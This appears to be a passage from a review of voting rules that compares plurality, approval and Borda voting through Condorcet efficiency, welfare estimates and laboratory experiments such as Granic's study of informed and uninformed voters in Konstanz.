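The figures for plurality and Borda follow from the probabilities in *On the Likelihood of the Borda Effect* (Kamwa, 2019). William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn proved that, under impartial culture, no other rule with fixed points for each place picks the Condorcet winner more often than Borda in a large electorate. Under impartial anonymous culture, however, Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker showed in *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency?* that the best such rule gives second place about 0.37 of the points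 for first place, instead of Borda's half. That rule does slightly better than Borda, picking the Condorcet winner about 92.5% of the time instead of 91.1%.

Approval does no better than plurality in this model because the number of options voters mark is unrelated to how much they like their second choice. It does better when some voters are indifferent between options, as Kamwa reports, and in some of those cases it beats Borda. If voters only divide the options into good and bad, approval always elects the Condorcet winner. Gehrlein and Valognes, in *Condorcet Efficiency*, found that partial indifference helps all the rules with fixed points. Requiring indifferent voters to rank every option, with ties broken at random, lowers the chance of electing the Condorcet winner.

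*Majority properties of positional social preference correspondences* (Diss and Gori, 2020) uses a harder test, in which a rule's whole ranking must agree with every majority preference. With three options and nine voters under impartial anonymous culture, Borda passed in 70% of simulated elections and plurality in 42%. With 51 voters under impartial culture, the figures were 70% and 34%. No rule could pass every time, because majorities sometimes prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

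They also proved that Borda always ranks one option above another if more than (m − 1)/m of the voters do (two-thirds when there are three options). Plurality can fail to do so even when the voters are unanimous, because options that nobody ranks first tie at zero. If only the winner matters, the two rules have the same guarantee, since neither elects an option when more than (m − 1)/m of the voters prefer a particular rival to it.

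### How much voters gain

Condorcet winners aren't always the options with the highest welfare, so Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, compared the rules by what voters gain. On his scale, 0% is the average result of picking an option at random and 100% is the result of always picking the option with the highest welfare. He assumed that each option's value to each voter is drawn independently from a fixed range, with all values equally likely. For three options and a large electorate, *Approval Voting* gives 75% for plurality, 86.6% for Borda and 87.5% for approval.

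These figures reflect how closely the points on a ballot match the value the voter places on each option. If values range from 0 to 1, a voter's three options are worth 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on average, and Borda's 2, 1 and 0 points have the same even spacing. But Borda gives a second choice 1 point whether the voter likes it almost as much as the first or hardly more than the third. Sincere approval voters approve it in the former case but not the latter, which puts approval slightly ahead. A ballot that gives 4 points to the first choice and 0 to the last, and lets the voter give the second either 3 or 1, does better still, at about 90%.

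Approval's result depends on voters marking exactly the options that are better than average for them. If everyone marked one option, everyone marked two, or each voter tossed a coin to decide whether to mark one or two, the figure would fall to 75%, the same as for plurality.

With k options, Weber's formulas are √(3k)/(k + 1) for plurality and √(k/(k + 1)) for Borda. For ten options, they give about 50% for plurality and 95% for Borda. He had no figure for approval with more than three options.

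### Why the assumptions matter

Borda picks the Condorcet winner more often than plurality does, by 14 percentage points under impartial culture but only 3 under impartial anonymous culture. Under impartial culture, all rankings are almost equally common in a large electorate, so every contest is close and small differences between rules often change the winner.

Real elections are rarely so evenly balanced. Kamwa cites a 1978 analysis by Andrew Colman and Ian Pountney, who used survey data on voters' rankings to study 261 three-way contests in the 1966 British general election. In 15 of them (6%), a majority preferred one of the losers to the plurality winner. The probability of such a result is 34% under impartial culture and 20% under impartial anonymous culture.

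These averages are also a poor guide to how plurality performs when a majority is divided. Under impartial culture, about a third of a large electorate ranks each option last, so a majority almost never agrees on the worst one. Under impartial anonymous culture, a majority does agree 56% of the time. But plurality elects a Condorcet loser in only 2.8% of all cases, so it elects the majority's last choice in at most 5% of the electorates with such a majority. Usually the majority isn't split evenly enough, or the minority isn't united enough, for the majority's last choice to win. Plurality will do much worse if there is reason to expect an even split, such as several near-duplicates of a popular option on the ballot.

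Weber's assumption that values are independent also leaves out near-duplicates, since people who like an option will usually like a close copy of it. His figures therefore overstate how well plurality does when near-duplicates split the vote, and may overstate how well Borda does when they add extra options to the ballot.

### Voters who are unsure of their own ranking

People often have to vote before they have made up their minds. Procaccia and Shah, in *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, represent such voters by giving each possible ranking a probability of being the voter's true one. They look for the group ranking with the fewest expected disagreements, counting one each time the group and a voter put two options in opposite orders. If all voters are certain, this is the Kemeny rule, which always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

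With ten options there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings, too many for anyone to state a probability for each. Procaccia and Shah proved that it is enough to ask, for every pair of options, how likely each voter is to prefer one to the other, and then add up these probabilities as fractions of votes. Suppose three voters are each 60% likely to prefer Blue to Red, and two are certain that they prefer Red. Blue gets 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 votes and Red gets the other 3.2, so Red ranks higher even though most voters lean towards Blue.

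Finding the best ranking can take an impractical amount of computation when there are many options. Procaccia and Shah showed that a random sample of voters for each pair of options is enough to get close to the best ranking with high probability, and that the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of voters.

Procaccia and Shah also studied voters who each have a most likely ranking, with other rankings becoming less likely the more they disagree with it. They proved that even when all voters are equally unsure, the best group ranking can differ from the Kemeny ranking of the voters' most likely rankings. When voters are very unsure, the best ranking minimises a combination of the Kemeny and Borda criteria.

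In the colour example, suppose all five voters are 60% sure of the order of any two neighbouring colours in their ranking. In this model, they are then 66% sure of the order of their first and last choices. Blue's three supporters give Blue 1.8 expected votes against Red, and Red's two supporters give Blue another 0.67, for a total of 2.47. Red gets 2.53 and comes first, as in the Borda count, although Blue would come first if everyone were certain. The two ballots that rank Red and Blue further apart count for more here because those voters are less likely to be wrong about the order, not because they feel more strongly about it.

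Most elections ask each voter for a single ranking, which loses information about how certain the voter is. If voters submit their most likely ranking, the result that disagrees least with those ballots can have up to three times the minimum possible expected disagreement. In the worst case, half of the voters are certain, the other half have no idea but happen to submit the opposite ranking, and the result follows the uncertain half.

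Procaccia and Shah found much smaller losses when they added simulated uncertainty to real rankings of items such as films and sushi. Ignoring the uncertainty increased expected disagreement by at most 1%. Much of the expected disagreement was unavoidable, because no group ranking can satisfy voters who want different things or don't know what they want. After they subtracted the unavoidable part, the ranking that ignored uncertainty often left some disagreement where the best ranking left none.

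## The laboratory experiment that varied both the rule and the information

We can't work out from theory how many options people will mark on an approval ballot, or whether voters who start out not knowing each other's preferences can find the best option by watching how earlier votes turn out. Granic tested both with 336 students at the University of Konstanz in Germany. They voted in groups of seven with the rankings and payoffs introduced at the start, where B is the Condorcet loser and D is everyone's second choice. Some students knew what every member of their group would gain from each option, while the others knew only their own gains.

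### What the students did and saw

The experiment had 12 sessions with 28 students each. Every session used one rule and one level of information, and each of the six combinations was used in two sessions. A computer sorted the students into four groups of seven and gave each student one of the three rankings. Each group held eight elections in a row with the same members and payoffs. The computer then formed new groups, reassigned the rankings and shuffled the labels of the options, so that the option in D's role might now be called A. The letters below refer to the roles in the original table. Each student took part in three of these series, or 24 elections.

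Each combination of voting rule and information should have produced 192 elections. Under plurality with full information, a computer error gave one series a different set of preferences. Granic dropped that series, which left 160 elections. The note to his chart of results gives the number as 128, but he also reports 1,120 ballots for this condition, which is 160 elections with seven votes each. The tied and untied elections in his slides on the experiment also add up to 160.

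The students sat in separate cubicles, voted anonymously and could not abstain. Each unit of payoff was worth 0.6 euro cents, so a voter earned about 60 cents when their first choice won and 24 cents when their last choice did. Students earned €10.66 on average for about an hour. Before each series, the payoffs changed at random by one to five units up or down, never enough to change anyone's ranking. Granic excluded students from fields that teach game theory or social choice theory.

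According to the instructions in his appendix, uninformed students could see their own payoffs while voting, along with a box listing how many votes, approvals or points each option had received in each of their group's earlier elections. The box was empty at the start of a series. After each election they also saw the outcome and what they had earned. They were told that they would never learn anything about the other members' payoffs. Informed students saw all of this and a table of payoffs for the whole group.

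So the first election of each series was the only one in which the uninformed students knew nothing about their group. After that, they could learn from the totals. By the second series, they also had some experience of how such groups behave, although nobody told them that the new group would have the same pattern of preferences.

### Who won

When several options tied, Granic credited each with an equal share of the win. A random draw decided which one the students were paid for. On his welfare scale, which runs from 0 to 1, a win by A scores 0, B 0.17, C 0.5 and D 1.

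| Rule | Voters | D wins | B wins | A or C wins | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Uninformed | 9% | 47% | 44% | 0.362 |
| Approval | Uninformed | 62% | 24% | 13% | 0.728 |
| Borda | Uninformed | 72% | 9% | 19% | 0.828 |
| Plurality | Informed | 54% | 35% | 11% | 0.625 |
| Approval | Informed | 75% | 17% | 8% | 0.837 |
| Borda | Informed | 73% | 7% | 20% | 0.834 |

Ignorance cost D about 45 percentage points under plurality, 12 under approval and 2 under Borda. Picking one of the four options at random would give an average welfare of 0.42, so the uninformed plurality groups did slightly worse than they would have done by drawing lots. (The winning shares in the table would put them lower still, at 0.29. The small random changes to the payoffs may explain the difference.)

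Granic concludes that approval and Borda let voters elect the Condorcet winner whatever they know about each other's preferences. This holds for Borda, but it slightly overstates how well approval works without that information. D, the Condorcet winner, won 71% and 78% of the elections in the two informed approval sessions, and 59% and 66% in the two uninformed ones. With only two sessions per condition, the gap could be chance, but it's large enough to take seriously.

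Under plurality, B's supporters also earned less when voters were uninformed, averaging 75.0 units per election compared with 82.6 when everyone was informed. This happened even though B won more often in uninformed plurality elections than in any other condition. When B lost, informed groups usually elected D, which pays B's supporters 80 units, while uninformed groups usually elected A or C, which pay them 40 and 60. The majority's earnings changed less. A's supporters earned 62.2 units when uninformed and 64.7 when informed, and C's supporters earned about the same in both conditions.

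### Early and late elections

Under plurality, B won much less often as a series of elections went on, which the averages don't show. In the first two elections of a series, B won 88% of the time in the median uninformed group and 58% in the median informed group. In the last two elections, the median group never elected B, with or without information. The table shows the uninformed groups' results at the end of the series.

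| Uninformed voters | All elections | Last election of each series | Last election of the third series |
|---|---|---|---|
| D wins, plurality | 9% | 29% | 38% |
| D wins, approval | 62% | 65% | 69% |
| D wins, Borda | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| B wins, plurality | 47% | 29% | 6% |
| B wins, approval | 24% | 24% | 6% |
| B wins, Borda | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| Number of elections per rule | 192 | 24 | 8 |

According to Granic, B loses about equally often under all three rules once voters have enough experience. He relies mainly on the last column, where each percentage is based on only eight elections. B's 6% equals half a win, and the 38% that D rises to under plurality equals three wins.

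The middle column shows that after seven rounds of practice, B still won 29% of elections under plurality and 24% under approval, but only 8% under Borda. Experience brought plurality close to approval at avoiding the worst option, but neither matched Borda. Plurality remained far worse than approval and Borda at finding the best option.

By the last election of the third series, informed plurality voters had caught up. They elected D 75% of the time, compared with 79% under approval and 85% under Borda, and Granic found no significant difference between the rules. But in three of the 20 informed plurality groups, A won more than half of the last four elections, although everyone could see in the payoff table that A was the worst option for the group as a whole.

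### Why uninformed plurality voters overlooked D

When voters had no information, 94% of A's supporters, 83% of B's and 88% of C's voted for their favourite in the first election of a series. The first totals therefore showed B ahead, A and C close behind, and few or no votes for D. From these totals, the majority could see that B was winning but not that everyone would have been fairly happy with D.

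Majority voters learned to vote strategically over the next rounds. The share who stuck to their favourite fell from 88.5% in the first two elections to 59.9% in the last two. But when they gave up their favourite, they usually moved to an option that already had votes. Over all rounds, A's supporters cast 24% of their ballots for C, their third choice, and only 11% for D, their second. C's supporters cast 18% for A and 10% for D.

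With full information, the same factions cast 67% and 55% of their ballots for D. The rule and the preferences were the same in both conditions, so the difference is good evidence that missing information kept plurality voters from choosing D. The result also fits the theory of voting equilibria.

The result then depended on which option the majority happened to settle on. In the last four elections of each series, A and C together won 53% of the time, B 30% and D 18%. One uninformed plurality group elected A in each of its last four elections, another elected B each time, another C and another D, although all four groups had the same preferences and used the same rule.

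D never won or shared a win in 16 of the 24 groups. In the other eight it tended to do well once it had appeared, and in three of them it won at least seven-eighths of the last four elections. It isn't clear how those groups found D. B's supporters may have helped, since they cast 9% of their ballots for D and had good reason to prefer it when A or C was winning. A few such votes would have been enough to make D appear on the other voters' screens.

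### How many options people approved

When they know nothing about each other's preferences, all of these voters should approve their top two options, and the random changes to the payoffs never alter this. The ballots they cast were quite different from this prediction. The table gives the share of each faction's ballots that marked only the favourite or exactly the top two.

| Voters | Favourite only, uninformed | Top two, uninformed | Favourite only, informed | Top two, informed |
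|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters | 38% | 51% | 19% | 45% |
| B's supporters | 58% | 29% | 50% | 33% |
| C's supporters | 28% | 54% | 25% | 52% |
| All | 44% | 42% | 34% | 42% |

Fewer than half of the uninformed ballots matched the prediction, but this is an imperfect test because the figures pool all eight rounds and voters were fully uninformed only in the first. Laslier's leader rule fits the ballots better. When D leads and B is second, it has majority voters approve their favourite and D, and minority voters approve only B. These were the most common ballots in each of the three factions, with and without information.

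The voters also reacted to results roughly as the theory predicts. After B won, majority voters were less likely to mark only their favourite, and B's supporters were more likely to mark only B. When A or C was competing with D for first place, Granic found that majority voters tended to stop marking D, while B's supporters became more willing to mark it. D therefore won because the majority used it to stop B and B's supporters used it to stop A and C.

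This strategy consisted almost entirely of choosing among sincere ballots. About 96% of uninformed approval ballots and 87% of informed ones were sincere, including the few that marked all four options. The main exception was that informed voters sometimes marked only D and left out their own favourite, as on 11% of the ballots from A's supporters.

These choices left D with a narrow lead. The shares of each type of ballot imply that uninformed voters gave D about 3.5 marks per election and B about 2.8, while informed voters gave D about 4.0 and B 2.6. A lead of less than one mark can easily disappear in a group of seven, which helps explain why B won a quarter of the uninformed approval elections. The small lead also fits the number of ties, since about 35% of those elections ended in a tie, compared with 31% under plurality and 17% under Borda.

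When uninformed, A's and C's supporters marked exactly their top two options on just over half of their ballots. Those votes, together with some from the minority, were enough for D to win most of the time.

### Why Borda survived so much manipulation

A voter in total ignorance should also rank sincerely under Borda. Fewer than half of the ballots did.

| Borda ballot | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
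| Sincere | 46.5% | 42.0% |
| Burying: favourite first, last choice above last place | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| Compromising: favourite second | 18.7% | 25.1% |
| Favourite first, last choice last, middle two swapped | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| Other | 3.5% | 6.5% |

The sincere ballots often came from people who voted strategically in other elections. Only 6 of the 112 Borda participants ranked sincerely in more than 20 of their 24 elections. The median participant switched ballot type 10 times out of a possible 21.

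Most of this manipulation involved D. Of the burying ballots, 57% put D last, usually when D was competing with the voter's favourite. D came first on 97% of the compromising ballots, mostly when an option the voter disliked was in contention. Of the 112 participants, 60 used both of these ballots at different times, depending on the previous results. Granic argues that D kept winning because the two kinds of manipulation cancelled out.

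We can check this roughly from the ballots. A burying ballot that puts D last takes 2 points from it, and a milder one that only swaps the middle two options takes 1. A compromising ballot that puts D first adds 1 point. If uninformed voters put D last on 57% of their burying ballots, as participants did overall, then manipulation lowered D's score by between 1 and 2 points per election from its sincere total of 14.

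Among uninformed voters, compromising offset only part of the damage that burying did to D. D still won because its lead under sincere voting was large enough, at 3 points over C and 5 over B. Informed voters buried less and compromised more, so the two effects came much closer to cancelling out. An option with a smaller sincere lead might not have won under the same strategic voting.

In theory, Borda voting also has an equilibrium in which burying lets B win, but no group settled into it. B won at most three of the eight elections in any Borda group. C's supporters were less likely to bury after B had won, so at least part of the majority responded to the danger. They could do so because they voted repeatedly and saw the totals between elections.

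### How far the results reach

Each condition had only two sessions. D won 2% of the elections in one uninformed plurality session and 16% in the other, so the average of 9% is quite uncertain. Granic's main regressions allow for similarities between elections in the same session, but they compare the rules across only six sessions, and informed with uninformed plurality across only four. Standard errors calculated this way are unreliable with so few sessions, so the very small p-values shouldn't carry much weight.

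A better test in his appendix compares only the groups from the first series, eight per condition, because students then changed groups and the new groups' results were not independent of the old ones. Among uninformed voters, D won significantly more often under approval and under Borda than under plurality (p < 0.001 for both). The difference between approval and Borda was not significant (p = 0.52).

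In these first-series groups, D won at least 34% of the elections in every uninformed approval group and at least 50% in every uninformed Borda group, but at most 25% in any plurality group. So it is very unlikely that D won less often under plurality only because of which students took part.

The evidence from the same groups is weaker for Granic's claim that, under every rule, informed voters elect D more often than the other three options combined. In the first series, that result was significant for approval (p = 0.02) but not for Borda (p = 0.25) or plurality (p = 0.47).

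A more serious limit is that all the groups had the same pattern of preferences, in which the Condorcet, Borda and welfare standards all favour D. This makes it easy to judge which rule did best, but it also helps Borda, which elects D unless strategic voting changes the sincere result. Approval benefits too, because voters valued their second choice highly. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the standards select different options, or when people only slightly prefer their second choice to their third.

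In *Voting for Compromises*, Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2022) tested the same three rules on four other payoff patterns. Approval and Borda were again better than plurality at selecting compromises, but all the voters knew one another's payoffs.

A and C are not near-duplicates either, since each faction values the other's favourite at only 60 units and prefers D to it. If a majority were split between two almost identical options, each faction would lose much less by accepting the other's favourite, and the two might unite more easily.

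The setting also made learning unusually easy. The students knew exactly what each option was worth to them, earned money only from the outcome, and voted eight times with the same six people. In a group of seven, one ballot often matters. Most people vote on something only once, with no earlier totals to consult, so the first elections of each series best match their situation. In the first two elections, B won 88% of the time in the median uninformed plurality group, 25% in the median approval group and never in the median Borda group. Plurality groups had more success in defeating B in later elections, but that would not help people who vote only once.

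Granic attributes the advantage of approval and Borda to their vote totals, which show D's broad support to voters who don't know each other's preferences. But both rules also count second choices directly, so D can win before voters learn anything from the totals. This direct effect seems to explain most of Borda's advantage, because uninformed groups hardly improved with experience. They elected D in 72% of all elections and in 72% of the last elections of each series. Under approval, they elected D only slightly more often in the last elections (65%) than overall (62%).

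A plurality election held after an approval or Borda poll would separate the two effects, because the poll would reveal D's support without changing how the final votes are counted. Granic recommends such polls as an easier reform than replacing plurality, but he didn't test them. His informed plurality groups elected D six times as often as the uninformed ones. That gives some reason for optimism about polls, but the informed groups had the full table of everyone's payoffs, which is much more information than a poll would provide.

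## Other laboratory experiments on split majorities and strategic ballots

About two decades before Granic's experiment, economists tested whether polls could remedy the problems of plurality voting when voters knew each other's preferences. Later studies looked at when people manipulate a Borda ballot, how much calculation voters can manage, and what happens when the fairest option does not produce the highest welfare.

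### Polls before a plurality election

In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996) modelled an electorate on Borda's example of a divided majority. At the University of Iowa, 168 participants voted in groups of 14 and earned the following amounts, depending on which option won.

| Voters | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
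|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |
| Welfare | $14.80 | $14.80 | $13.80 |

Blue loses to either rival by 8 votes to 6, which makes it the Condorcet loser, but it wins a sincere plurality count with 6 votes to 4 each for Orange and Green. There is no Condorcet winner, because Orange and Green tie. The experiment therefore measures only how well each rule avoids the worst option. Everyone could see the whole table.

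Each session used one voting rule, either with a non-binding poll before every election or without polls. Groups voted eight times with the same members and were then reshuffled, which produced 48 elections per session. The table shows how often Blue won, with ties counted as shares of a win.

| | Plurality | Approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without polls | 26% | 19% | 10% |
| With polls | 20% | 15% | 11% |

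There was only one session in each cell, so these differences are suggestive at best. The gap between plurality and the other two rules is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064), and the effect of polls isn't significant either.

In 44 of the 48 plurality polls, either Orange or Green was ahead of the other, and that option won or tied for first in all but three of the elections that followed. Orange and Green were level in the other four polls, after which Blue won three elections and tied for first in the fourth. So the polls helped the majority only when they gave it a reason to choose one of its options over the other.

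Earlier elections could serve the same purpose. Without polls, three of the six plurality groups soon settled on one majority option and elected it from then on. In another group, two supporters of the trailing majority option kept voting for it, which left Blue tied with the leading majority option for six elections in a row. In a fifth group, some of Blue's supporters voted for the trailing majority option. This encouraged that option's supporters to return to it, and Blue tied for first in the next two elections.

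Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993) had already studied plurality with a similar electorate in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*. Polls significantly reduced how often the Condorcet loser won. The winner was usually whichever majority option came first on the ballot, and groups with polls often alternated between the two majority options. An arbitrary signal like ballot order does no harm when the majority's options are equally good, but with Granic's voters it could just as easily lead the majority to A, the worst option for the group.

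All these voters knew how many people preferred each option. In *Multicandidate elections*, Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2017) made voters uncertain about how preferences were distributed across the electorate. They found that voters then mostly voted sincerely, whereas without the uncertainty voters concentrated their votes on one candidate, who almost always won. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier note in their review of this work that the uncertainty also led to more frequent and costly failures to coordinate. This supports Granic's finding that not knowing others' preferences hurts plurality voters in particular.

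### The same electorate under approval and Borda

The results for the Iowa groups changed a lot over time, which the averages do not show. The next table again gives Blue's share of the wins, calculated from the rankings that Forsythe and colleagues list for every election without polls.

| | First election | Elections 1–4 | Elections 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 67% | 40% | 13% |
| Approval | 0% | 24% | 14% |
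| Borda | 0% | 6% | 14% |
| Number of elections per rule | 6 | 24 | 24 |

In the first election, when the groups had no shared history, Blue won four times out of six under plurality and never under the other rules. By the second half of the series, the rules were about equally good at preventing Blue from winning. Plurality had improved a great deal. Borda had apparently become slightly worse, although three of Blue's wins came in the same round and could be chance.

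Burying could explain a decline under Borda. If everyone ranks sincerely and Blue's supporters divide their second places evenly, Orange and Green get 15 points each and Blue gets 12. If one Orange supporter instead ranks Green last and one Green supporter ranks Orange last, all three options tie at 14. A third such ballot puts Blue ahead. Without polls, majority voters buried their rival on 19% of their ballots, or about 1.5 ballots per election, so the typical Borda election was close to a three-way tie. Blue's own supporters failed to rank it first on 19% of their ballots, and Blue might have won more often if they had always done so.

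The third-placed option received 28% to 30% of all points under Borda and 26% to 29% of all marks under approval, but only 10% of the votes under plurality. Close races gave Blue more chances to win, but it never won an approval election by more than one vote or a Borda election by more than one point.

Majority voters guarded against Blue more when it had recently done well, which helps to explain this. Under approval voting, they were more likely to mark both majority options if Blue had led the previous count or poll. Under Borda, they were more likely to rank the other majority option below Blue if Blue had trailed.

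Blue's supporters seem to have understood this, because they tried to look weak in the polls. Under Borda, 72% of their poll responses did not put Blue first, and many of those were abstentions. Majority voters also misled each other. In Borda polls, 58% of their responses could never have been the best ballot in a single real election, compared with 7% in plurality polls. Borda polls had a clear leader 42 times, and that leader won or tied for first in only 18 of the elections that followed.

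This is a warning for anyone who wants to use ranked or approval polls to reveal a compromise, but it isn't decisive, because Forsythe and colleagues always used the same kind of ballot for the poll and the election that followed. If a ranked or approval poll came before a plurality election, a majority voter would have less reason to exaggerate Blue's strength or hide support for a compromise. Voters who don't know each other's preferences would also find it harder to tell which lie would help them.

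### Knowing the preferences and knowing the ballots

Voters can know a lot about each other's preferences without knowing how the others will vote. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, separated these two kinds of knowledge in Borda elections at the University of Bonn. Committees of three chose among four options, with no divided majority. The first voter's preferences were W > X > Y > Z, the second's X > W > Y > Z and the third's Y > X > W > Z.

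| Ballots | W | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 | X |
| First voter submits W, Z, Y, X | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | W |
| First voter submits X, W, Y, Z | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 | X |

The first voter can get W elected by burying X, but W then leads by only one point, and Y wins if the second voter swaps W and Y. In the experiment's currency, the first voter earned 14 if W won, 9 if X won, 3 if Y won and nothing if Z won, so burying X could gain the voter 5 but risked losing at least 6.

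The 144 participants took each role once, in a new committee each time, and saw no results until the end. The other two voters knew only their own payoffs. When first voters also knew the others' preferences but not their ballots, only 11% to 17% cast a ballot that would have made W win if the others had voted sincerely. When first voters saw the actual ballots as well, they manipulated in 50% to 52% of the cases in which it was possible.

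Voters who knew only the others' preferences weren't mostly sincere, however. Close to half (47%) moved X, their *second* choice, to first place. X would have won anyway if everyone had been sincere, but the extra points protected it against surprises. Kube and Puppe call this "satisficing", or settling for an acceptable result instead of pursuing the best one. In the questionnaires, participants said they wanted to avoid their third or fourth choice. These ballots raise the likely winner's score, so they counteract burying.

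In a follow-up, 96 new participants each voted once, knowing nothing about the others' preferences. In the first role, 81% ranked sincerely, as theory recommends, and in the other two roles 73% did. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a one-off Borda vote under total ignorance. Some of those who did not rank sincerely apparently felt that simply reporting their payoffs was too little to do after coming to the laboratory.

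Kube and Puppe also varied whether W or X gave all three voters the same payoff, keeping the rankings fixed, and found no significant difference in manipulation. They call the 50% rate an upper bound for real elections because real voters rarely know so much. That claim may be too strong, because their participants voted only three times and learned nothing between votes. People who vote repeatedly and see the totals have more opportunity to learn how to manipulate.

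Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared strategic behaviour under the three rules, using a model in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about the other voters. Sincere votes and best responses (votes that served the voter best given what the others did) were both most common under plurality and least common under Borda. A sincere vote can also be a best response. This suggests that people often depart from their true ranking under Borda without gaining from it.

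### When voters calculate

Voters can only manipulate a result if they can work out how. *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) tested this with rules of varying difficulty, but did not include Borda. The 734 participants in Lille, Montreal and Paris voted in groups of about 21 or 63. Five candidates stood at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20, and each voter also had a position on the line. Voters earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner. They knew that the group was spread evenly along the line, and they saw the results of each election. Each rule applied to four elections in a row.

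The centrist at position 10 is the Condorcet winner. In a group of 21, it beats either moderate 12 to 8, with one voter indifferent. But if everyone votes sincerely under plurality, each of the five candidates gets about a fifth of the votes, with the centrist slightly behind the moderates.

| Rule | Elections won by the centrist |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 49% |
| Plurality with a run-off between the top two | 54% |
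| Approval | 79% |
| Single transferable vote | 0% |

Under the single transferable vote, people rank the candidates. In each round, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and each of their ballots goes to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. The centrist always dropped out because the moderates picked up the eliminated extremists' votes.

Plurality voters quickly learned to vote strategically. In the first election 69% of votes were sincere, but by the fourth only 45% were. By then, 80% of voters were choosing the nearer of the two leading candidates. The leading pair differed between groups, so whether the centrist won depended on where the early votes happened to fall.

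Under approval, Laslier's leader rule correctly predicted 87% of the decisions to mark or not mark a candidate. Voters violated sincerity in only 1.5% of the possible pairs of candidates. That matches Granic's ballots, in a larger and quite different electorate. It also makes the leader rule a more plausible description of behaviour, since voters only need to know who is leading and who is second.

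Good strategy is harder to work out in a run-off election. Voters at positions 7 and 13 should often have supported the centrist in the first round, because the more distant moderate could win a run-off between the two moderates. But 80% voted for the moderate they preferred. Most voters seem to have simply chosen their favourite among the top three candidates. Under the single transferable vote, where strategy is nearly impossible to compute, about 90% of the pairwise comparisons between candidates on the ballots were sincere. Blais and colleagues conclude that people vote strategically when the reasoning is easy and otherwise follow simple rules or vote sincerely.

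Experiments have produced mixed results on whether run-offs help divided majorities. Blais and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Rebecca Morton and Thomas Rietz in which the minority's option won much less often with a run-off than under plurality. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2019) also studied a divided majority, but found no significant difference between the two rules in outcomes or welfare. Voters coordinated strongly under both rules, and the run-off had the disadvantage of often requiring a second round.

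### A majority unsure which of its options is better

The voters in these experiments knew what each option was worth to them. Bouton and colleagues also tested their model of an uncertain majority in the laboratory. They gave each majority voter a private hint about which of the majority's two options was better. The minority always voted for its own option, so it could not react strategically as Blue's supporters did in Iowa.

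An example with invented numbers shows the dilemma these voters face under plurality. Suppose each of twelve majority voters has a two-in-three chance of receiving the correct hint. If they all follow their hints against a minority of seven, the better option wins about 73% of the time and the minority's option 23%. Against a minority of nine, the better option wins only 29% of the time and the minority's option 71%. If all twelve instead agree in advance on one option, the minority's option never wins, but the option they agree on is the better one only half of the time.

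The participants behaved much as this suggests. All plurality groups kept following their hints when the minority was small. When it was large, every group eventually stopped following the hints and united behind a single option.

Approval voters could do both things at once by marking two options. They did so more often when the minority was larger, as the model predicts, but overall they did so less often than predicted. Many participants always marked both options, and many others always marked only the one their hint favoured. A larger minority mainly changed the sizes of these two groups. Bouton and colleagues extended their model to let voters with the same hint behave differently, and this version fitted the ballots well.

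Approval gave the majority higher average earnings than plurality in every treatment, including when hints were more reliable about one option than the other. The majority's earnings under approval came close to what a planner who saw every hint could have achieved. Approval voters also made fewer strategic mistakes and settled into a stable pattern faster when the minority was large, even though they had more ballots to choose from. These results strongly support approval when a majority shares the same interests.

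### When the fair option and the efficient option differ

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier designed payoffs so that the standards that favour Granic's D conflict with each other. In most of their elections, there were three equal-sized groups of voters, each with one "selfish" option that favoured it. The compromises were an "equal" option, which paid everyone the same, and an "efficient" option, which had the highest total payoff but was bad for some voters.

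| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish 1 | 95 | 55 | 45 | 65 |
| Selfish 2 | 45 | 95 | 55 | 65 |
| Selfish 3 | 55 | 45 | 95 | 65 |
| Equal | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Efficient, Societies 2 and 3 | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| Efficient, Society 4 | 62 | 58 | 90 | 70 |

The equal option was on the ballot in Society 1, the efficient option in Society 2, and both in Societies 3 and 4. In the first experiment, 180 people in Cologne voted in groups of six. They could see the full payoff table but did not see results between elections. The next table shows a result for each rule. For Societies 3 and 4, this is the most common kind of winner.

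| Society | Plurality | Approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal wins 39% | Equal wins 74% | Equal wins 97% |
| 2 | Efficient wins 33% | Efficient wins 55% | Efficient wins 38% |
| 3 | A selfish option wins 54% | Efficient wins 58% | Equal wins 65% |
| 4 | A selfish option wins 70% | Equal wins 58% | Equal wins 73% |

In Societies 1 and 4, the equal option is also the Condorcet winner, and approval and Borda both usually elected it, although a different option had the highest welfare in Society 4. Societies 2 and 3 have no Condorcet winner because majority preferences form a cycle. In these societies, approval elected the efficient option much more often than Borda did. Two of the three groups ranked that option second, and the third ranked it last. A last-place ranking lowers an option's Borda score the most, but under approval it has the same effect as narrowly missing a voter's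 approval.

The choice between approval and Borda depends partly on how much weight one gives the worst-off voters. The option that left a third of the voters with 40 units won less often under Borda than under approval. In Society 3, it won about a quarter of the Borda elections and 58% of the approval elections.

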